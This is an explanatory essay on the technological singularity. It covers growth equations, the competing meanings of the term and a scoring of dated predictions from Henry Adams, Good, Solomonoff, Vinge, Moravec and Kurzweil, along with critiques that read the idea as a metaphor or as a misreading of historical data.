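# The technological singularity as prediction, metaphor or misreading of historical growth

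## What a singularity is and three ways to read the idea

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a supposed future break in history caused by accelerating technical progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). In the best-known version, which the statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965, machines repeatedly design better machines and soon surpass human ability. Other versions emphasize economic growth, the merging of people with their technology, or a point beyond which nobody can predict the future.

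The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. Accounts differ on which sense futurists borrowed. In the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues trace the usage mainly to black holes, while the computer scientist Ed Felten derives it from mathematics in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Readers with the mathematical sense in mind will look for a curve that goes to infinity, while those thinking of black holes will look for a limit to foresight.

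### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, the time it would take to double at its current rate, stays constant at about 70 years for growth of 1 per cent a year and about 23 years for 3 per cent. The yearly gains keep getting larger, but the quantity never reaches infinity in a finite time.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself keeps rising. One equation covers both cases. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of the world economy over twelve thousand years, writes it in a form equivalent to

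dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, t is time, dy/dt is the amount y gains per unit of time, and s is a constant that sets the pace. Divide both sides by y, and the left side becomes the percentage growth rate and the right side s·y^B. So B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, then y^B is 1 at every size, the rate is always s, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a bigger y grows at a higher rate, which makes it bigger still, and the solution is

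y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity. A date at which a curve does this is called a finite-time singularity, and every positive B, however small, produces one. With B = 1 the solution is K/(T − t), where K is 1/s. This is the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, and other positive values of B give powers of expressions of the same form.

A growth rate need not depend on size. If two islands' populations each grow by 1 per cent a year, their joint population also grows by 1 per cent, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. The rate can depend on size because people affect one another. They compete for limited resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Roodman gives this explanation, following the 1960 paper that fitted this equation to world population and put T on 13 November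 2026. A positive B means copying outweighs competition.

Suppose a hyperbola is 100 years from its singularity, and set K at 100 so that the quantity starts at 1. After 50 years it is 100/50, or 2. The next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5, because each doubling takes half the remaining time. An exponential that also doubles in its first 50 years takes another 50 years for every later doubling.

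| Years elapsed | Hyperbola, 100/(100 − t) | Yearly growth rate of the hyperbola at that moment | Exponential that doubles every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.8 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 3.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 3.9 |
| 100 | no finite value | no finite value | 4 |

During the first fifty years, the two curves never differ by more than about 6 per cent, so anyone whose figures had a 10 per cent error could not have told which curve they were looking at. Fifty years later, one curve has gone to infinity and the other has reached 4.

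Infinitely many doublings fit into the century only because 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to exactly 100. If the doubling times shrink towards zero more slowly, such as 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 (50 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), their total eventually passes any limit, and the growing quantity never becomes infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an equation that behaves in roughly this way, dA/dt = A·log(A), where A is the capability of an AI system. Its solution is a double exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord (2026) therefore warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* against treating all superexponential growth as growth towards a singularity.

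The S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/C), where C is the ceiling and the term in brackets slows the exponential growth as y rises. Yearly gains peak at the inflexion point, which is half the ceiling, and then shrink. When y is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a hundredth of its original value, and at 10 per cent by only a tenth. Early data therefore give very little information about where the ceiling lies, or whether there is one. Growth in anything that uses up matter or energy must eventually reach a ceiling, or at least slow down. Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which any exponential overtakes. It is much less clear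 whether knowledge has a ceiling.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that any modeller in the field does. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching reality some time before T, just as an exponential stops matching an S-curve. The hyperbola could fit for only a short time and still cover many orders of magnitude. Sandberg draws a comparison with the theory of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities. Physicists take these as marking the limits of the theory and keep using it everywhere else. The impossibility of infinity is therefore a poor objection to the technological singularity, but a curve with a finite T is not enough to forecast a technological singularity either.

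### A quantity, its acceleration and a break in history

Eden and colleagues wanted to turn the idea into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and they counted a text as about the technological singularity if it combined acceleration with discontinuity. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, later identified three parts of a singularity hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024): a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

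Authors have picked different quantities, including computations per second per dollar, economic output, and the density of energy flow in living and technical systems. Thorstad picks the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves. How testable the hypothesis is depends on this choice. Statisticians can estimate gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, but intelligence has no agreed unit, and it is hard to say what doubling it would mean.

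"Acceleration" is also ambiguous. A quantity that rises from 1 to 2 and then to 4 grows at a steady percentage rate but by increasing absolute amounts, so exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Thorstad points out that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Most authors who write about an intelligence explosion have faster growth in mind and model it with a hyperbola. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. The growth also has to last, and a few years of rapid gains do not establish that it will.

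The discontinuity does not follow from the growth curve. K/(T − t) is smooth at every date before T, so identifying a year in which history breaks takes a further premise about what the growth does to people. Writers differ widely on how large that change must be. The philosopher David Chalmers considers machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Felten's post, thought most people would accept a large enough rise in economic growth rates, and mentioned 10 and 100 per cent a year. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even the coming of superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than any human one, but denies that this step would matter more than earlier steps in cosmic evolution. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, calls Chaisson's argument powerful, and adds superintelligence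 to the definition as a third mark beside acceleration and discontinuity, where the 2012 volume had taken it as implied.

Together, these parts form what Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration. Its premises are that technical progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades, and that if it does, it will radically transform bodies, minds, societies and economies. Its conclusion is that this transformation is likely. Critics have mostly disputed the premise that the acceleration will continue.

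### Nine meanings of one word

Not everything that goes by the name fits this form. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | Claim | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Exponential or superexponential |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
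| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and so become smarter still | Strong feedback, no fixed curve |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds far beyond the human level come into existence | None in particular |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | None in particular |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | None in particular |
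| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, up to a crisis | Often superexponential before the crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the point where it starts to slow | S-curve |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | Finite-time singularity |

Sandberg knows of few people, if any, who find infinite progress plausible. The other eight meanings have defenders, many of whom mix several in one text. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, identifies three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. Sandberg's main groupings are much the same.

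Some of these claims are incompatible. If the singularity is an inflexion point, it is the moment when acceleration ends. The strong form of the Accelerating Change school holds that technology follows smooth curves and is therefore predictable, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon past which prediction fails. Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. In a simple model that Sandberg describes, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. Machines all look about equally stupid for a long time, then cross the narrow range between a dull and a brilliant human, which onlookers see as a sudden leap. This would not count as a singularity under the test in *Singularity Hypotheses*, though it might change history as much as any of the other scenarios.

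The confusion persists in recent claims about AI. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Two months later Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted a similar claim. In *AI singularity explained*, a newspaper account of these remarks, Shivam finds that each use of the word reflects a different position. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the speakers had defined it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he considers several definitions, including technology beyond human control, the merging of humans with AI and the loss of our ability to foresee the future, and concludes that none of them describes the present.

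### Prediction, metaphor and misreading

As a prediction, the singularity is a claim about the future that can turn out false. To be testable, it needs a quantity, a level that quantity will reach, and a date or range of dates. It gains support if the quantity reaches that level on time, or if growth rates rise on schedule before then. It loses support if growth levels off, and fails if the date passes before the quantity reaches that level. Without a date, supporters can postpone it indefinitely. Some versions include a milestone that outsiders can check, such as an AI system that builds its own successor without human direction. Fast progress in general is a weaker sign. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said in reply to Altman.

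Read as a metaphor, the singularity is a comparison between a change in history and a black hole, whose event horizon is the boundary past which no outside observer can see. Such a comparison can be apt or misleading, but it cannot come true or fail on a given day. It is apt if people really can foresee less about life after the change than earlier generations could about the changes ahead of them. It misleads when people assume that history shares features of a black hole that it lacks. There is some evidence of this in Sandberg's complaint that the word has led many to assume a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Bostrom, commenting on Altman's remark, observed that someone who falls into a black hole may be unable to tell when they cross the horizon, which would be an odd property for a break in history.

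A misreading is an inference that the data or the method does not support. The figures for remote centuries may be guesswork, or the author may have chosen the turning points that make the curve bend. A step change, a one-off rise from one growth rate to a higher one, can look like continuous acceleration. The case for a misreading is stronger if the curve fails an out-of-sample test (a comparison with data not used to fit it), or if a curve with no finite T fits just as well, as in the first fifty years of the example above. It is weaker if the curve keeps fitting new data and independent evidence supports a mechanism that would produce it.

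These readings can be combined, because a prediction can come true even if the argument for it misreads the historical data. For example, someone might fit a hyperbola to poor estimates of ancient population and read off the year 2045. If machines do transform the economy that year, for reasons unconnected with population, the prediction will be correct but the argument for it will still be worthless. Equally, a careful extrapolation can turn out wrong because of a war or an epidemic. A writer can also hold that there is a horizon to foresight without giving a date.

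Evidence against the old growth curves therefore bears on only some of Sandberg's nine meanings. Sandberg thinks historical series can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon, because using them requires assuming that the process behind the singularity is already under way. If every hyperbola fitted to the past turned out to be a mistake, accelerating change would lose much of its support, but Good's 1965 argument about machines that design machines would be unaffected.

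## Dated predictions since 1909 and how they fared

The American historian Henry Adams calculated that human thought might reach its limit in 1921. He made the calculation in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909, which his brother published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams pictured thought as a substance that passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam. He put one phase change around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned thought from religion to mechanics, and another around 1900, when electricity and radium made physics unintelligible to people trained on machines.

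To date the next change, Henry Adams needed a law of acceleration. He first tried the fall of a comet towards the sun but found it far too slow, since by his reckoning the power available to society had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. He then took a "law of squares" from electricity, under which each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts the square root of its length in years. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is a little over 17, so the Electric Phase would end in 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another century, the same calculation put that limit at about 2025.

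Both dates, which Adams offered "merely for the amusement of guessing", have passed. He did not make clear what should happen on them, since he allowed for either a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces. Neither began in 1921. The second date falls in the middle of an AI boom, but Adams deserves little credit for that, because his only reason for adding a century was that a cautious physicist might wish to wait that long.

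The rule also has a flaw that no data could fix, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, which gives a next phase of 60 months, or five years. The series then ends in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay, while in decades it ends around 1978. With years as the unit, repeated square roots approach 1, so phases of just over a year could continue forever, and the series ends in 1921 only because Adams chose to stop there. His rule is better described as a misreading than as a prediction or a metaphor.

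### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" first appears in this history in an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The obituary has only one sentence about this idea, with no date, quantity or mechanism, and Ulam leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word. He also writes that von Neumann's guesses about politics and war up to 1945 were mostly right, but that his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong.

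I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he finished his first draft in April 1963. He was therefore allowing a little under 38 years.

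The century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had called "more probable than not". A forecaster who uses that phrase expects to be wrong fairly often, so one miss is mild evidence against his judgement. It is even weaker evidence against the mechanism, which describes what such a machine would do once it existed. Good believed that its designers would first have to understand more about the brain or about thought, and he sketched a theory of how groups of nerve cells might store meaning. A theory of that kind includes no rate of progress from which to estimate a year.

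Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, turned a similar loop into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In these equations, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

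Money buys artificial researchers, and researchers raise the amount of computing that money buys. He set A so that a community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c appears squared, growth is hyperbolic for any positive R.

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware matching one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars. With the price halving every four years, that sum would fall to 100 million dollars in about forty years. If someone then spent ten million a year, the "infinity point" would follow about 11 years later, around 2036. He did not expect an actual infinity, but forecast growth of at least a hundredfold by then. His equation reaches hundredfold growth only about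 six weeks before infinity, so this caution hardly changes the date. An error in the starting price would change it more. In an afterthought he conceded that brain-sized hardware might cost three to ten times his figure, which alone would delay the date by 6 to 13 years, though he thought an opposite error in the number of machines required would offset this.

Solomonoff also listed milestones on the way, including a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and one that could read almost any English text and store what it learned. He called the general theory the most critical bottleneck and estimated it would take 1 to 50 years. Machines have since learned to handle English without the kind of theory he had in mind, so at least one milestone came out of order.

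Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the term "technological singularity", forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", in answer to the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The abstract gives a tighter forecast that the technological means would exist within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

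Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, which is close to Vinge's window. A minority thought that single neurons might compute so much that the machines of the day were ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. It did not level off, according to figures that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 2024, when a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Vinge's sign that no singularity was coming has therefore not appeared, though continued hardware improvement does not show that a singularity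 has occurred.

### Moravec's equations without a calendar

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put Vinge's idea into a few lines of algebra. He assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V and the solution is V = −1/t, which is infinite at t = 0. The singularity remains if people also keep adding knowledge at their old pace. Moravec scaled away all the constants, so t = 0 does not correspond to any particular year.

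He then called his own premise "surely too optimistic". In the equation, a new discovery multiplies the effect of older ones, but in practice it often makes an older one obsolete, and searching a growing store of knowledge takes computing power. So he weakened the link between knowledge and computing speed. If speed merely equals knowledge, growth is exponential, but if speed rises with the square of knowledge, the singularity returns. In a message quoted in Hanson (1999), *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney doubted the more basic premise that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. He thought diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers would prevent this.

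Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which is the general growth equation with B equal to 1/n. The singularity comes at t = n. If x initially grows by 2 per cent a year, one unit of time is 50 years. x then becomes infinite after 50 years with an exponent of 2, after 500 with an exponent of 1.1 and after 5,000 with an exponent of 1.01. Predicting a date this way requires knowing the exponent very precisely, and Moravec did not estimate it.

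### Kurzweil's threshold for 2045

The best-known dates are Kurzweil's, which he bases on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As he explains it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He expects the trend to outlast any particular technology, since it held for electromechanical calculators before transistors existed. He has sometimes described growth faster than exponential. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years up to 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote the article. But he doesn't fit a hyperbola to these figures, and he insists that his singularity doesn't involve an infinite rate of change. He illustrates the acceleration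 with a separate chart of evolutionary and technical milestones, but doesn't use it to calculate the date.

Fitting a hyperbola to growth data produces a date, because one of the constants to estimate is T, the time at which the curve goes to infinity. An exponential has no such time and no other distinctive point, so anyone who wants a date from it has to choose a threshold.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. He estimated that a thousand dollars would buy 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s. With the world spending a trillion dollars a year, each year's new machines would then perform at least 10^26 computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. He did not call this the Singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He chose the later date because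 he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 computations per second by the mid-2040s, giving one year's new machines a billion times the power of all human brains.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument step by step and finds no explanation for the figure of a billion. The figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but that gives no reason for passing over the early 2030s. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil argues brain research will bring fast progress in software, but doesn't compare the speed of that progress with that of hardware.

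A rise from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings, which would have to come every five months to fit between about 2032 and 2045. But the 11,200-fold gain since 2005 works out at one doubling roughly every sixteen months. The table starts from equality with all human brains in 2032, holds spending constant and gives the year in which one year's new machines would pass each multiple of that level.

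| Multiple of all human brainpower | Doubling every 5 months, as 2045 requires | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 16 months, as since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| One thousand | 2036 | 2042 | 2045 |
| One million | 2041 | 2052 | 2059 |
| One billion | 2045 | 2062 | 2072 |

So the trend can continue as it has since 2005 and still reach the threshold more than 25 years late. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the world was on schedule for 2045. He has kept that date even though he now speaks of a different quantity, people augmenting themselves with millions of times the computing power of their own biology. His earlier figure of a billion compared a year's new machines with all of humanity.

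Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 are easier to check. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* reports his prediction that by 2029 an AI will pass a valid Turing test, in which a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he also predicts that scientists will have finished reverse engineering the human brain by the same year. A machine might well pass the test without scientists understanding the brain that well, so one prediction could prove right and the other wrong.

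### Failed, open and too vague to score

| Author | Event and date | What the date rests on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Thought reaches its limit in 1921, or about 2025 | Square-root rule applied to three centuries | Failed |
| Ulam | An "essential singularity", undated | No date given | Too vague |
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000, more probably than not | Personal judgement | Failed |
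| Solomonoff | Artificial researchers outdo human ones a hundredfold, about 2036 | Price of computing, plus feedback | Open |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Moravec | Infinite computer speed, undated | No date given | Too vague |
| Kurzweil | AI passes a valid Turing test by 2029 | Trends in hardware and brain research | Open |
| Kurzweil | Machines a billion times as powerful as all human brains, 2045 | Price of computing and a chosen threshold | Open |

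Adams drew his dates from a historical curve, as did the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues. Their 1960 curve had population becoming infinite on 13 November 2026, which passed three weeks ago without this happening. Solomonoff, Good and Moravec argued from a mechanism, and Vinge and Kurzweil combined the two approaches. The groups are hard to tell apart by results alone, because the predictions based on curves have missed and so has the only mechanism-based prediction whose date has passed. Eight rows are also a very small sample.

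A missed date does more damage to a prediction based on a hyperbolic curve than to one based on a mechanism. The curve itself gives the date, so if the date is wrong, the curve is wrong too. A mechanism can survive a missed date because the date usually comes from a separate estimate. Solomonoff based his on the price of computing and was too cautious. He allowed forty years for a thousandfold fall, but Kurzweil's figures show a larger one since 2005 alone. If hardware had been the only obstacle, Solomonoff's infinity point should have come well before 2036. It has not come, which suggests that software was harder than hardware, as his own worry about the general theory implied. The ability to survive a missed date is also a weakness, because waiting cannot refute an argument like Good's and, for the same reason, can do little to confirm it.

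### Whether repeated failure discredits the idea

Critics often cite lists of missed dates as evidence against the whole idea. One online tally, Boys Who Cried AI, treats Vinge's prediction as expiring in 2023 because his abstract gives thirty years, but it omits his window to 2030. A fair list needs to include the latest date the author gave, which leaves Vinge's prediction four more years.

Even a correct list of failed predictions contains less evidence than its length suggests. If ten people predict superhuman machines for ten different years before 2000, the absence of any such machine by 2000 refutes them all. The tenth failure adds no evidence about the machines beyond the other nine, although it may be evidence about forecasters. Also, until a one-time event happens, every past date predicted for it will have been wrong.

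Each year without an ultraintelligent machine is some evidence against its ever arriving. If someone in 1965 had given an 80 per cent chance to its arrival within the next 150 years, spread evenly over the period, then after sixty years without one, 48 of those 80 percentage points would remain, along with the 20 for no arrival at all. The chance would therefore fall to 48/68, or about 71 per cent. Someone who had put most of the probability before 2000, as Good did, would have to lower the chance much further. In either case, the main things to revise are the predicted timing and confidence in the method that produced it.

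Good's date was too early, which is a reason to treat the remaining dates with some suspicion. The latest date in each forecast has also moved back over time: 2000 in Good's paper of 1965, about 2036 in Solomonoff's of 1985, 2030 in Vinge's of 1993 and 2045 in Kurzweil's of 2005. The pattern resembles the horizon that Platt complained of, always a few decades ahead, although these are different people predicting different events. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 and 2045 for more than twenty years, and the nearer date is now three years away. If no machine can pass a properly run Turing test by the end of 2029, he will have failed by a standard he chose himself. Vinge's range ends a year later.

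## The case for reading the singularity as a metaphor

Adams, Good and Kurzweil disagreed about dates, but all three expected something to happen. In Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the physicist Richard Jones instead argues that anyone who speaks of the technological singularity is using a metaphor from mathematics and physics, and asks how well it fits.

### The singular point and the event horizon

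In mathematics, the singular point is the date T at which K/(T − t) goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to such points, with technical progress as the function that goes to infinity. In physics, the singular point is the centre of a black hole.

The event horizon is a surface around the singularity at the centre, about three kilometres out for a black hole with the mass of the sun. Nothing that crosses it can return, including light. But nothing becomes infinite there, and a traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would feel nothing unusual.

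Vinge's claim about unpredictability matches a black hole's event horizon. He wrote that at the singularity people will have to give up their existing models and "a new reality rules" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). He reasoned that minds greater than human ones would be shaping events, and people cannot foresee what such minds will do. This claim is about what observers can know, and it can be true without any quantity becoming infinite. The technology writer Kevin Kelly treats the horizon as the singularity in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, where he defines a singularity as a threshold past which nothing about a falling object can be known.

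Someone who predicts infinite or near-infinite growth has to show that the growth rate of some quantity keeps rising, whereas predicting a loss of foresight requires evidence that forecasts are getting worse, for example that five-year technology forecasts fail more often than they used to.

Some horizons, like the one at sea, recede as a traveller approaches, while others, like a black hole's event horizon, do not. If people in 1900 could foresee about twenty years of technical change, and people in 2000 could foresee about the same, then the limit of foresight recedes like the horizon at sea, and nobody will ever reach it. Vinge's stronger claim requires the reach of foresight to shrink towards nothing as some date approaches.

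### Why an exponential always looks steep

Jones's objection to Kurzweil is that exponential growth has no singular point. He doesn't rule out growth fast enough to have one, because people use technology to develop more technology. But the remaining problems also get harder, and he leaves open which effect is stronger. His example of an acceleration that stopped is the industrial revolution, when growth sped up and then settled at a higher rate.

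He also doubts that any single number can measure "technological progress". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney similarly argue in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on one scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Without a single quantity to plot, there is no curve on which to look for a singular point.

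Kelly argues that the singularity is an illusion created by the way exponential growth looks on a chart. If something doubles every ten years, half of its current level has come in the last ten years and seven eighths in the last thirty. A chart scaled to fit the latest value will always show a long flat stretch and then a near-vertical rise at the right-hand edge. Someone who drew such a chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kelly concludes that it "is always near" and never comes, and he reposted the essay after twenty years because he thinks people still fall for this illusion.

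Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts the point about shape. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. The neuroscientist Anil Seth draws a sceptical conclusion from the same fact in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He says that every position on an exponential seems to be a critical one, so the impression of being at a critical point is very bad evidence that we are at one.

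Kelly's argument is correct for exponentials, and it defeats any argument based on how steep a chart looks, but it does not work against a hyperbola. In the hundred-year example from the first section, the quantity grows by 2 per cent a year after 50 years and by 4 per cent after 75. An observer who knows the form of the curve can divide 1 by the growth rate to get the time left, which is 50 years at the first point and 25 at the second. Both calculations give year 100. Observers on an exponential would each see a steep rise just ahead of them and never agree on a date. Checking whether the percentage growth rate has risen can therefore distinguish Kelly's illusion from a real singular point, although this requires good data over a long period.

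Kelly also argues that people cannot perceive such a transition while they are in it. He imagines someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago announcing that the group has started to talk, and the others having no idea what he means. Language transformed human life, but the people who acquired it did so gradually and could not have noticed a break. Kelly expects a real shift to a new level of organisation, but he rejects the idea that it will have a date and expects life to seem ordinary throughout.

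### When a model predicts infinity

Physicists are used to equations that give infinite answers. *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (Hut, 2017) uses the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled a nucleus as planets circle the sun. By the physics of the time, a circling electron should radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus in far less than a second. Because the model treated both as points, the distance between them would fall to zero and the force would become infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that real atoms would collapse, and over the following decades they developed quantum theory, which has no such collapse.

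Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, thinks the same of black holes. Physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for an inner core that nobody understands yet, and he believes people outside physics have mistaken the shorthand for a belief in real infinities. Jones gives a case where the cause of the infinities is known. The physicist Sam Edwards described long-chain molecules as threads that wiggle at every scale. His theory produced infinities because it left out the fact that real molecules are made of atoms and stop wiggling at that size. It still worked very well at larger scales.

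An infinity in a growth model therefore shows that the model will fail at some point, but not what will happen instead. In Hut's example of the atom, the predicted collapse never happens, while in his example of a black hole, matter does collapse, to densities far beyond anything on Earth, and only the last stage of the calculation is in doubt. A hyperbola fitted to economic growth might fail in either way, since growth could level off early or only after transforming the world.

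Hut also complains about people who extrapolate exponentials such as Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. An exponential involves no division by zero, so the lesson of the atom does not apply to it, but his simpler warning that every such trend has a limited range of validity does.

### Stories of salvation and destiny

Other critics ask why the idea appeals to people when they consider the evidence for it so thin. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denies that technological change is accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power before she died in the 1960s, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of computing.

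In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, the essayist Freddie deBoer reports that of every thousand American babies, about 100 died before their first birthday in 1900, 30 in 1950 and 20 in 1970, and a little under 6 die now. Most of the absolute fall in deaths per thousand came before 1950. In percentage terms, though, the rate fell almost steadily, by about 2.4 per cent a year before 1950 and a little over 2 per cent a year since. Neither measure shows acceleration, and only the absolute one shows a marked slowdown.

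Comparisons of whole lifetimes depend even more on what one counts. A reader who commented on Nordmann's article had the same impression as Nordmann, but changed his mind when he tried listing the changes since about 1957 and found how many there were.

Nordmann also criticizes careless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts inferred that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. A twentyfold gain every four years would have given about 180,000 letters a minute by then. The enthusiasts overlooked how intensely users had to concentrate to send each bit, which faster electronics would not change. Nordmann thinks such stories survive because researchers in large collaborations have to take claims from other fields on trust, and he objects that the "singularitarian myth"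 distracts from problems that technology is already causing.

Kelly gives the singularity a religious reading, comparing Kurzweil's version with the Rapture, when some Christians believe Jesus will lift the faithful into heaven without their dying. In both, people who live long enough receive repaired bodies and eternal life. The science writer John Horgan once thought the singularity's believers were a harmless cult of people too clever to worship God, who worshipped technology instead. In *The Singularity Cult*, he now takes the idea seriously, partly because ChatGPT surprised him and partly because some of the richest men in the world hold a version of it.

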